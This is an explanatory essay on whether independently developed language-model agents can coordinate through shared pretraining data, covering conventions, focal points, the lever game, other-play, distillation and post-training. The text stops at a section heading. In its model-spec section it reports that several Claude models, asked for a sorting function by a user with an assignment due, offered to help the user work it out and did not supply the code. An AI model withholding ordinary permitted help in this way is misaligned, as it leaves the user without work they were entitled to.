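# Whether shared pretraining data makes independently developed language-model agents compatible

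## How agents trained apart come to hold different conventions

A language model is a program that has learned to predict text. An agent is a language model set up to pursue a task by taking actions, with its own instructions, tools and memory. Companies build their agents separately, but these agents increasingly have to work together. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of the coding software Cursor, where agents running on different companies' models write parts of the same program. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, who wrote the paper, expect the same in robotics and driving, where language models write control code that has to cope with machines from other makers.

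Before language models were involved, researchers had already found that an agent may work almost perfectly with copies of itself and then fail with an equally good agent developed elsewhere, although neither does anything that would be considered a mistake in isolation. A few ideas from game theory and one very small game help explain how this happens.

### Common interests, conventions and focal points

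The simplest setting is a common-interest game, in which all players receive the same payoff, so they can fail only by choosing incompatible actions. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, stress that the players' preferences must be identical, not just symmetric. Two rivals for a single prize have symmetric preferences, while teammates who win or lose together have identical ones if neither cares who scores the winning point. Human teammates usually do care, so people rarely meet the condition exactly, but a developer can easily meet it by giving two agents the same goal.

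Sharing a goal does not determine which action each agent should take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) illustrates this with two people who want to have dinner together at either Luigi's or Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they go to the same restaurant and 0 if they do not. They could succeed at either restaurant, and they have no reason to prefer one over the other.

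Two people who dine together every week and always go to Luigi's have a convention. On the philosopher David Lewis's standard definition, from 1969, a convention is a regularity in how the members of a group behave in a recurring situation. Everyone conforms to it and expects the others to conform. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions, and wants everyone to conform so long as nearly everyone does. There must also be an incompatible regularity that everyone would have wanted to follow instead if nearly all the others had been following it. Driving on the right is a convention because driving on the left would have worked as well. This last condition rules out behavior such as eating, which everybody does but which has no such alternative.

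Lewis also required all of this to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone in the group knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. This requirement fits AI agents badly, and some philosophers have rejected it for people too. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that they still speak by convention, because they could have learned another language with the same effort. An agent that has only practised with copies of itself is in much the same position. For such agents, it is enough to define a convention as one of several equally good ways to coordinate, which works only because the others follow it too.

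People can often coordinate even where no convention exists yet. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), the economist Schelling (1980) describes asking people to imagine that they had to meet somebody in New York City. They had not arranged a place and could not communicate, and the other person faced the same problem. A majority of his small and admittedly unscientific sample chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. When he asked them to guess the hour as well, nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, meaning an option that people choose without communicating because it stands out to all of them and each can expect it to stand out to the others.

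Schelling wrote that what stands out "depends on time and place and who the people are". Answers to his question about where to meet someone in New York changed in this way. In *Thomas Schelling*, an interview with Steelman (2005), he explained that many of his respondents in the 1950s were students in New England, where most men and women attended separate colleges. Couples met in New York, where the trains ran to Grand Central, and waited at the information desk. When he asked later students, they almost never gave that answer.

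### The lever game

Focal points work because options have names, histories and looks, and the lever game removes all of these. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) asked what a player should do with an unknown partner when each must pull one of ten unlabelled levers. The players get a reward only if they pull the same lever. If every lever is worth 1.0, a player can do no better than choose at random, and the pair's expected reward is 0.1. In a variant of the game, one lever is worth 0.9 and the other nine are still worth 1.0.

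The usual way to train agents for such a game is self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Suppose it starts by pulling all ten levers about equally often. A lever's average reward is its payoff multiplied by the chance that the copy pulls it too, so at first the 0.9 lever earns slightly less than the rest, and training makes the agent pull it less. The random starting values will slightly favour one of the other nine. That lever earns slightly more, so both copies pull it more often, which raises its average reward further, until both pull it every time and collect the full 1.0. Hu and colleagues point out that the 0.9 lever is the only one this kind of training never settles on.

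The agent now earns the maximum score in training. But a second agent, trained in a separate run, has settled on its own 1.0 lever for equally accidental reasons. The chance that both chose the same lever is one in nine, so their expected score together is 1/9 × 1.0, or about 0.11. Testing separately developed agents together is called cross-play. As expected, Hu and colleagues found over 30 training runs that agents from self-play earned 1.0 in training but failed with one another.

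Two strangers who both pull the 0.9 lever earn 0.9, less than they would by matching on any other lever. But it is the only lever that each can single out and expect the other to single out too. Schelling had noticed something similar when he asked people to choose a meeting place on a map with one house and many crossroads. Eleven people chose the house and would all have met, while the other four each chose a different crossroads.

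Whether to pull the 0.9 lever depends on who the stranger is. It earns nothing with a partner trained by self-play, and *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) notes that the best reply to a population of such partners is to pick at random among the nine 1.0 levers. If the partner instead pulls the 0.9 lever with probability s and otherwise pulls one of the nine at random, the 0.9 lever earns 0.9 × s on average and any particular 1.0 lever earns (1 − s)/9. The two are equal at s ≈ 0.11, so the 0.9 lever is the better choice if even one stranger in eight has considered how to coordinate with strangers and therefore pulls it.

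Hu and colleagues coined the term zero-shot coordination for working successfully with an unfamiliar partner at the first meeting, without prior agreement or practice. They asked what training method firms should agree on if their agents will have to deal with one another in situations nobody can list in advance, such as self-driving cars in traffic. Their answer, other-play, still trains an agent with a copy of itself, but it randomly relabels the copy's game in ways that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged, and maximises the average payoff over all such relabellings. In the lever game, the relabellings shuffle the nine levers worth 1.0 and leave the 0.9 lever in place, so always choosing the same one of the nine averages 0.11, while choosing the 0.9 lever averages 0.9.

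The same thing happens in games too large to work out by hand. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and can share what they see only through a limited number of hints. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with a leading self-play method, varying the network and the random seed. The agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners but 2.52 with each other. In one mismatched pair, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card" and its partner took it to mean "play your second". Adding other-play raised the average between separately trained agents to 15.32 and left the average with training partners unchanged.

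Other-play does not fully solve the problem. Hu and colleagues argued that it was the best rule designers could agree on, but Treutlein and colleagues showed that this holds only if a game has a single best solution under the other-play objective. When several incompatible solutions tie, separate training runs can arrive at different ones, so agents must again guess which one their partners learned. Designers could fix this by agreeing on a tie-breaking rule, but, as Treutlein and colleagues observe, zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid relying on such arbitrary agreements.

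### Two ways of keeping score

Many games have roles, such as giving a hint and receiving one, and two agents may do better one way round than the other. The cross-play score therefore averages both assignments:

XP(A, B) = ½ × [J(A in role 1, B in role 2) + J(B in role 1, A in role 2)]

Here J is the expected payoff. If a pair scores 6 when A gives the hints and 2 when B does, its cross-play score is the average, 4. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the gap between self-play and cross-play with two chess players greeting each other, one offering a handshake and the other a fist bump. If matching greetings have a payoff of 1 and mismatched greetings −1, each habit scores 1 in self-play, but the two together score −1 in cross-play.

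Hayler and colleagues apply the formula to language models. For agents that choose their moves one at a time, they count two instances of the same model with the same instructions as self-play, because developers may tune a model to work well with copies of itself. Such a pair may still disagree, since a language model usually picks its answer at random from several likely ones.

Because of that randomness, games where the players only have to name the same thing need another measure. The match probability is the chance that two agents, choosing independently, pick the same option. If one agent picks option x with probability p(x) and the other with probability q(x), the match probability is the sum of p(x) × q(x) over all options. Suppose two agents each have to name a colour. Agent A says red 80% of the time, and blue and green 10% each. Agent B says blue 80% of the time, and red and green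 10% each.

| Pair | Sum over red, blue and green | Match probability |
|---|---|---|
| A with a copy of A | 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 | 0.66 |
| B with a copy of B | 0.01 + 0.64 + 0.01 | 0.66 |
| A with B | 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.01 | 0.17 |

Two agents guessing at random would match a third of the time, so A and B do worse together than if they had no preferences. Making them more consistent would not help, because if each always named its favourite colour, same-model pairs would always match but A and B never would.

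A related measure, the coordination index, is the chance that two players drawn at random from one group picked the same option. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare models with people. In one of the paper's examples, two players must name the same number between 1 and 100. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs of answers succeed, yet people often manage it by converging on focal points such as 1, 50 or 100.

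### What goes into a language-model agent

Language-model agents normally read a description of a game and then act, whereas the agents in the lever game learn by playing thousands of times with a copy of themselves. The description is also in words, so the levers have labels again. Hu and colleagues had deliberately set aside Schelling's kind of answer because it relies on labels that mean something to both players through a context they already share. Whether two language models share such a context depends on how their developers produced them.

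In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict a very large body of mostly human-written text. Separate developers train on much of the same text, since they all draw on the public web, reference works, books and published code. But each developer filters and weights the text in its own way and adds material that others lack, and the leading companies seldom publish the full mixture. Each training run also starts from its own random values, as the lever-pulling agents did.

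Post-training covers all the later training that shapes how a model behaves, including training on human ratings, written principles and rewards for completing tasks. It also gives the model its usual persona, the character in which it answers. Developers share many post-training methods and some public data, but their ratings, principles and tasks are largely their own. In a small experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on American rules for making way for an emergency vehicle by pulling over to the right, and another on Indian rules, which in their set-up meant pulling over to the left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for the model without the extra training. The experimenters introduced the conflicting rules on purpose, so the result shows that later training can override the effects of shared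 pretraining, but not how often it does so by accident.

Agents can also differ in their instructions, which the company or person deploying them writes, and in their scaffold, the software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to it. Two agents on one job may well receive the same task description, and some scaffolding software is public. But Hayler and colleagues think independent developers are unlikely to use the same model in the same scaffold, a common assumption in earlier research on cooperating language models.

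Two companies' agents don't normally practise together at any stage in this sequence, so any conventions they have in common must come from what their makers share, the largest part of which is pretraining text. The question is whether that is enough for the agents to work together when they first meet.

One view is that shared pretraining data makes independently developed agents compatible. Human writing is full of conventions and clues to what people find obvious, so models trained on largely the same writing should make largely the same arbitrary choices. A competing view is that post-training, instructions and scaffolds undo this common start. Aharon and colleagues warn that different models may have different notions of what stands out, and in a signalling game that Hayler and colleagues ran, Gemini 3 Pro used a lit lamp to mean "cat" while GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog". Another competing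 view is that a common start hardly matters, because agents can talk to each other or adapt as they go. Hammond and colleagues note that when agents want the same thing, one can announce its move and the rest can follow. This does not solve the problem when there is no time to talk, when talking takes too many resources, or when the agents do not mean the same thing by their words.

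## The case that shared human text supplies common conventions

Imagine two coding agents from different companies working on the same program. One has to write a file of instructions for the project, the other has to find it, and they have not agreed on a name. Programmers almost always call this file README, and a vast number of public projects contain one. The first agent will probably use that name and the second will probably look for it. The optimistic view of language-model agents extends this example to conventions in general. It has four premises:

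1. Separate developers train their models on much of the same text.
2. That text shows which of several equally good options people usually take.
3. A model that learns to predict the text picks up these preferences.
4. Two models with the same preferences will choose alike without having met.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) gives overlapping training data as one cause of agents behaving alike.

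Text records conventions even when nobody is writing about them. The usual name for an instructions file, for example, appears wherever programmers share code, so no manual has to explain it. Agents that learn a game only by playing it have no comparable source of conventions. Hayler and colleagues describe word meanings as an additional means of coordinating, which such agents have found hard to use.

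Two models can predict people's choices accurately and still choose differently from each other. Suppose programmers name the folder for their helper functions "utils" 60% of the time and "helpers" 40% of the time. Two models that sample names at these frequencies will match with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. If each model always picks its more probable name, they will always match, even if one puts "utils" at 60% and the other at 75%. The argument is weakest where people are almost evenly divided, because a small difference in training data can then give two models different top choices.

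### How far the training data overlap

The largest common source is Common Crawl, a nonprofit's collection of more than 300 billion web pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that it grows by 3 to 5 billion pages a month, nearly half of them in English. Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login, which excludes a lot of social media. Developers' own reports show that they have used it widely. *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) lists versions of GPT, Llama, PaLM, Jamba and Phi, published between 2020 and 2024, that all trained on parts of Common Crawl. The GPT, Llama and PaLM models also trained on Wikipedia and books.

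Developers filter the crawl before using it, and their filters keep different pages. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) compares public corpora that separate teams built this way. FineWeb-2 and HPLT 2.0 share 9.19 billion tokens of Turkish (a token is a word or part of a word). For Arabic, C4 and CulturaX share 9.16 billion tokens, but CulturaX and ArabicWeb24 share only 0.41 billion. The overlap can also be a large part of one corpus and a small part of the other. According to *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), 58% of the Tamil text in C4 also appears in CulturaX, but only 7% of CulturaX's Tamil appears in C4.

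A developer can also avoid this common pool. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes an openly licensed collection that draws on many sources besides web crawls. The paper reports that the collection contains less than 2% of the pages and 1% of the domain names from the 1,000 largest web domains in FineWeb.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mC4, the multilingual version of C4, has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and only 600,000 of Javanese. The English part of C4 leans heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news. If models share conventions, they are probably those of people who write English online, and two agents working in Javanese have little Javanese text in common.

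Counting shared pages probably understates how much two training sets have in common. Two developers could train on entirely different programming projects, and both models would still learn that projects usually include a README. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on separate sets of images of the same kind, such as faces, learned similar representations. The optimistic argument requires only that the two bodies of text reflect the same habits.

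Li and colleagues also ran a controlled test of whether overlap in training text makes models more alike. They divided a small body of text, either Shakespeare or simple stories, into 80 blocks and gave pairs of small language models training sets of equal size that shared anywhere from none to all of their text. They then compared the models' internal representations of the same passages. The more text a pair shared, the more similar the representations were, even for Wikipedia text that neither model had trained on. This is direct evidence that shared text causes similarity, which comparisons of commercial models cannot easily provide. But the models were tiny, and each pair had the same architecture. The test also measured internal similarity, and two models can represent a passage similarly and still make different choices.

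How much the training data of the strongest models of late 2026 overlaps is largely a guess, because developers now disclose so little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the topics companies were most secretive about. Almost all developers use public web data, but Wan and colleagues observe that this supply is nearly exhausted. Developers have therefore added text from their own users, material licensed from publishers and online platforms, new writing by paid workers, and synthetic data generated by models. Much of this is private to one company, so the share of training data that developers have in common may be shrinking.

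Open models are not much better documented. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked 41 releases whose developers had published at least the model. Only two adequately broke down their pretraining data by language, and only three by subject area. Meta's first Llama report listed the sources of the model's training data and the proportion taken from each, but Meta's later reports contain nothing equivalent.

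### Learning from another model's outputs

Models can also become alike through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but some also distill their rivals' models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as the models these companies copied from.

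The companies wanted abilities such as reasoning, but a model that trains on another model's outputs cannot separate that model's skills from its habits. If Claude's code always puts helper functions in a folder called "utils", a model that learns to program from that code will probably do the same. This source of shared conventions may be shrinking. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest from Claude by around 90 to 99%. However, models that have already learned from Claude will keep what they learned.

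AI-written web text has a similar effect, though unintentionally. People post chatbot output online, web crawls collect it, and other developers train on it. Outsiders can't easily judge how much this matters, because developers rarely explain in detail what they filter out.

Both routes make agents more compatible, but they complicate the argument that shared human text supplies the conventions. If a Chinese model and Claude choose the same folder name, each may have learned it from human programmers, or one may have learned it from the other. Comparing the models' choice with the one people usually make helps distinguish these explanations.

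### Human data in game-playing agents

Before language models could act as agents, researchers were already using human data to steer agents towards particular conventions, because self-play had failed to do so. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that agents that learned to communicate only by playing with copies of themselves would almost certainly not arrive at English.

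*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) showed that an agent can learn a group's conventions from very little data. In its traffic simulation, ten agents moved around a grid, earning 1 point for reaching a goal and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right, and an agent did badly when moved to a group with a different convention. The researchers then trained a new agent through self-play, rewarding it both for reaching its goals and for matching 20 observations of the group it would join, two for each member. This agent learned the group's convention. An agent that only imitated the observations, without self-play, did not learn to drive well.

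So few observations were enough because self-play taught the agent how to drive, and the data only had to determine whether it chose left or right. The method also worked in a game where a speaker uses 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to. The speaker can assign symbols to landmarks in 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways, and agents from separate self-play runs could not understand each other. In a third game, two agents could each collect plants worth 1 point or catch a stag together for 5 points each. They never learned to hunt the stag through self-play alone, but often did when given a moderate amount of data from agents that hunted it.

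In all three games, the observations came from other trained agents that already shared a single convention. Web text comes from many groups whose conventions conflict. For example, it describes both driving on the left and driving on the right. A model trained on it still has to work out which convention its partner follows.

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested how well agents play with people. They built a simple version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot and serve the soup. For each of five kitchen layouts, they recorded about 16 games between people, trained a model to imitate the players, and then trained an agent with that model as its partner. Sixty people then each played with one agent, either this one or one trained by self-play. Those paired with this agent scored higher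 than those paired with self-play agents in three kitchens, and about the same as the best of the self-play pairings in the other two. In one ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents played as if everyone would go round in the same direction, and they kept colliding with people, who followed no such rule. Carroll and colleagues think most of the gain came from the agent adapting to its partner's play. Their result is stronger evidence that training with human-like partners helps than that human data passes on a particular convention.

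Bakhtin and colleagues applied the idea to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory and need one another's support. In the version they used, players cannot talk and have to signal through their moves. An earlier agent trained by self-play, DORA, did very well with copies of itself and poorly with six human-like players. The new agent, Diplodocus, started from a model that imitated human games and paid a penalty for straying from it:

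value of a strategy = expected reward − λ × distance from human play

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. λ sets how strongly the agent is tied to human play. When two actions earn the same reward, the penalty determines how the agent chooses between them.

The folder names show what this does to a convention. Suppose two agents get 1 point for choosing the same name and nothing otherwise, people choose "utils" 60% of the time, and λ is 0.5. If p is the probability that each agent chooses "utils", the best each can do against the other satisfies

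p / (1 − p) = (0.6 / 0.4) × e^((2p − 1) / 0.5)

which gives p ≈ 0.87. Since this is the only solution, agents from separate training runs reach it too, and they match about 77% of the time. Two people choosing at the human rate match 52% of the time, and agents from separate self-play runs, each fixed on one name at random, match 50% of the time. Human data thus turns a mild shared preference into a fairly reliable convention. The tie has to be strong enough, however. With λ at 0.2, a pair that starts out on "helpers" will stay there.

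Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in 200 games against 62 people, with one agent and six people in each game. Both versions had higher average scores than every person who had played more than two games. Diplomacy rewards competition as well as cooperation, so these games don't test coordination alone. The same approach worked in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players share one score. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* that their agent did better than expert players when each teamed up with a varied group of people.

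In the Diplomacy work, self-play that began from an imitation of human play, but without the continuing penalty, still produced strategies that drifted away from human conventions. Pretraining likewise gives a language model a human starting point, but does not guarantee that the model will keep to human conventions through later training.

Hu and Sadigh (2023) brought language models into this line of work in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*. In their game Say-Select, Alice can see which of five balls add a point and which subtract one, but Bob cannot. Alice can only say a number from 1 to 5, and Bob then picks a ball or ends the game. A ball is worth nothing once he has picked it. Many codes would score equally well, but people would naturally have Bob pick the ball Alice names and end the game when she repeats a number.

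Hu and Sadigh gave a language model a written instruction, such as "Select the same number as Alice", and a description of the current situation, and had it rate how well each possible action fitted. They then added this rating to the agent's own estimate of what each action would earn. The rating served the same purpose as the human games used in Diplomacy, and the agent learned the natural code. A language model with about 6 billion parameters could not play the game alone, because it failed to work out when Bob should stop. In Hanabi, different instructions led to equally strong agents with different styles, and people played better with an agent when they knew its instruction.

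This shows that a language model can connect a description of a convention with the actions that conform to it. But a person chose the convention and put it in the instruction. For the optimistic view to hold, models must arrive at the same convention without being told which one to use.

### What the view predicts

If shared text supplies common conventions, mixed-model pairs should match far more often than chance and nearly as often as same-model pairs. Agents from different companies should also mean the same things by their words, so mixed teams should lose little through misunderstanding. If only same-model pairs do well, the conventions must come from something developers do not share.

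If shared human text supplies the conventions, models should agree most where human habits are most consistent. They should nearly always name a project's introductory file README, agree less often on the name of a folder for helper functions, and agree no more often than chance on whether a lit lamp means "cat" or "dog", unless human writing happens to favour one of the two. Agreement should also be difficult in situations that people have never written about because only AI agents face them.

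If shared human text supplies the conventions, models that agree should mostly agree on what people would choose. Agreement on answers that people rarely give would instead point to distillation, AI-written text or similar post-training. Aharon and colleagues, who tested more than 20 models, caution against assuming that language models share people's cultural and perceptual background.

If agents' common preferences come from shared human text, they should survive post-training and change little with a new persona or a reworded task. Translating the task could change them, since writers in each language have their own habits. Models trained on unusual data, such as Common Corpus, should match the others less often, although a fair test would require developers to disclose more about their training data.

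## The case that later training and deployment undo the common start

Pretraining leaves a model with a range of possible answers, with different probabilities, because its training text shows people doing the same thing in several ways. On the sceptical view, post-training, instructions and scaffolds determine which answer the model gives. Each company handles these differently, so models that began with much the same range of answers end up with different habits.

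### How sharpening turns a small lean into a fixed habit

Suppose two companies' models have learned from text in which "utils" and "helpers" are almost equally common folder names, and each model chooses "utils" 55% of the time and "helpers" 45% of the time. They match with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, or about half the time. If post-training then sharpens both models until each always gives its more likely answer, both will choose "utils" and match every time.

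If the second model instead learned from slightly different text and leans 45 to 55, its favourite is "helpers". Before post-training, the two models match with probability 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495, and hardly anyone would notice the difference between them, but after the same sharpening they never match.

If a and b are the amounts by which each model's chance of choosing "utils" exceeds one half, then

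match probability = ½ + 2ab

Sharpening increases the magnitudes of a and b without changing their signs, so it helps two models that lean the same way and harms two that lean in opposite directions. The table shows this effect when each model starts with odds of 55 to 45 and training sharpens those odds by raising them to higher powers.

| Power applied to the odds | Each model's chance of choosing its favourite | Match if favourites agree | Match if favourites differ |
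|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no sharpening) | 55% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| 5 | 73% | 61% | 39% |
| 10 | 88% | 79% | 21% |
| 20 | 98% | 97% | 3% |
| Complete sharpening | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Two models' favourites differ more often when people are more evenly divided. Suppose each model's probability of choosing "utils" differs from the human rate by a random error, typically about 5 percentage points. If 52% of people choose "utils", the two models have different favourites about 45% of the time, so after complete sharpening they match only about 55% of the time. If 60% of people choose it, the favourites differ only about 4% of the time, so completely sharpened models match about 96% of the time, compared with 52% without sharpening.

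Sharpening alone is therefore a weak argument for the sceptical view, except where competing human habits are almost equally common. The argument becomes much stronger if companies also steer their models toward different habits.

### How post-training sharpens and pushes

Training on rewards can strengthen a model's preference for one answer over another even when both earn the same reward. If two folder names work equally well, the model still tries its favourite more often, so training reinforces that name more often. In the lever game, one lever became the favourite in much the same way. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves a version of this for language models. Among correct answers, those the model already favoured are more likely to gain probability, and they gain more of it. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse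 in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the effect follows from maximising average reward, so it persists even when developers tune the training carefully.

Training on human ratings can also push a model in a particular direction. Developers commonly maximise a reward while penalising distance from the starting model, as the Diplomacy agent Diplodocus did with human play. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the solution to this problem. For two options, with λ again setting the strength of the tie, it comes to

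odds after training = odds before training × e^(reward gap / λ)

When λ is small, training turns a slight difference in reward into a strong preference. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the example of two synonyms. Even if people have no strong preference between them, the trained model will use one nearly all the time. If 55% of raters prefer the first word, the standard model of ratings gives a reward gap of about 0.2. A model that began with no preference will then choose that word 88% of the time with λ at 0.1, and 98% of the time with λ at 0.05.

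Suppose two identical models both prefer "utils" to "helpers" by 55 to 45, with λ at 0.05. One company's reward favours "utils" by 0.12 and the other's favours "helpers" by 0.12. After training, the first model chooses "utils" 93% of the time and the second chooses "helpers" 90% of the time, so their match probability falls from 50.5% to about 16%. A reward gap this small could come from a few raters' tastes, even if neither company cared about folder names.

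There is also evidence that ratings push different companies' models in the same direction. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which raters tended to favour answers that untuned models already found likely, even when the alternatives were equally correct. If most raters reward the conventional answer, post-training will strengthen shared conventions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites work that found very similar outputs across many families of post-trained models. Post-training does not have to make answers less varied, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models give more varied answers than the people they are meant to imitate, and that training on examples can correct both too much variety and too little.

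Dierking and colleagues tested how easily training can reverse a model's initial lean. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, where each answer expressed one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism against collectivism. They trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards each side of six such differences. When trained directly on example answers, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions early in the first pass through the data. This happened for both sides of all six differences, even where the original model had leaned the other way. It also carried over to questions about work and family, two subjects excluded from the training.

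The same training made the models worse at following instructions to take the other side. This matters for coordination because the obvious remedy for clashing defaults is to tell each agent which convention to use. Models that failed to follow the instruction usually also failed to recognise which answer it called for. The loss was reversed in Llama-3.1 by training it to recognise both sides, which raised its ability to follow either instruction from near zero to over 90%, while its default answers mostly stayed the same.

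Dierking and colleagues trained on a single one-sided signal to isolate its effect, whereas companies combine many objectives, so real post-training should be less extreme. Cultural values also matter more than folder names, and a model might still follow an instruction about a file name after it has stopped following one about individualism.

### The driving experiment

Hammond and colleagues gave the most direct demonstration that later training can break coordination when they trained copies of GPT-3.5 on either American or Indian driving rules. They used GPT-4 to turn each set of rules into questions and answers about emergency lanes, giving way and related manoeuvres, which people then reviewed. In each simulation, an emergency vehicle approached from behind on a two-lane road. A GPT-4 model with vision described the scene in words, and the two GPT-3.5 models each chose an action, such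 as moving to the right lane or keeping their speed. Hammond and colleagues counted a failure whenever conflicting moves blocked the vehicle's path.

The American and Indian models failed in 31 of 40 simulations, against 2 for the pair without the extra training. This is striking because the American and Indian models shared all of their pretraining and most of their post-training, far more than two companies' models would share.

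But the conflict was built in, and the comparison lacks a pair of models trained on the same rules. Without one, it is hard to say how many of the 31 failures came from the conflicting rules and how many came from extra training making the models worse drivers in general, although Hammond and colleagues report that the models often disagreed about which side to move to. They also note that the experiment left out the complex sensors and continuous controls of real vehicles. The baseline paired a model with itself, so its low failure rate doesn't show how well untuned models from two different companies would do.

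A company does nothing wrong by tuning its cars for American roads, but this becomes dangerous if it sends them to a country with other rules or if a model cannot tell which rules apply where it is.

### Written rules for behaviour

Companies also train their models to follow written specifications of how they should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two reasonable values, such as doing what a user asks and protecting the user's business. For each request, a model wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it) and scored all twelve responses on it.

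On more than 220,000 requests, at least two of the twelve models disagreed significantly. Only one of the 66 possible pairs had to disagree for a request to count, but on more than 70,000 requests most of the models diverged substantially. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so models would presumably disagree less often in ordinary work.

The differences often followed company lines. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, Gemini and Grok emotional depth and critical thinking, and OpenAI's models efficiency and technical excellence. For some other values, such as business effectiveness, individual models differed without a clear difference between companies. In one case, a user with an assignment due the next day asked for a function to sort a list of numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus offered to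 help the user work it out instead of simply supplying the code. An agent that delegated such a task and expected code back would have had to ask again.

Zhang and colleagues caution that the differences between companies could come from pretraining data as well as from later training and specifications. Their results for OpenAI suggest that a common specification does not make models behave alike. Five OpenAI models, all trained to follow the same published document, still disagreed strongly on more than 26,000 requests. In a sample of 1,000 of these, three judging models found by majority vote that all five responses complied with the document in 17.9% of cases. When a document permits several answers, models face the same problem as players in the lever game.

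The judges also disagreed about what the document meant. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each read the full specification and judged the same 5,000 responses. Each pair of judges reached the same verdict on 68% to 77% of them. In one case, Gemini accepted a refusal to rewrite a Holocaust survivor's account in youth slang, while Claude judged that the rules allowed the rewrite because the text belonged to the user's family. A common rulebook for different companies' agents would have to be much more precise than this specification to settle arbitrary choices.

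These models date from 2024 and 2025, and companies have since replaced most of them. The study measures how models respond to users, and two models that prefer different values might still name files alike. It does support the sceptical view on tasks where values affect how agents divide the work, for example when one agent checks everything and its partner assumes speed matters most.

### Instructions and scaffolds

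Even the persona or wording of a request can change an agent's choice, and scaffolds have their own conventions. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examined the source code of coding agents and found five that can start a subagent (a second agent that handles part of the job), each in a fundamentally different way. OpenAI's Codex CLI gives the model separate commands to start a subagent, send it input, resume it, wait for it and close it. OpenCode assigns subagents to roles such as planning or exploring and limits which tools each role can use. Two models with identical habits would still delegate work differently in these two programs.

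If two agents differ because of their scaffolds, a company could in principle remove the difference by switching scaffolds, but companies increasingly train models to work with a particular scaffold. Schmid reports in *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* that all three companies train their models with the same tools, prompts and environment that their products use. The model then learns habits that suit one product, and these may persist when it is used elsewhere.

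Models can also share more than pretraining, as the three companies show. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot, and Chroma started from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. Cursor's model and Moonshot's own therefore also share a good deal of post-training, and should be more compatible than two models built from scratch.

### Practising with one's own copies

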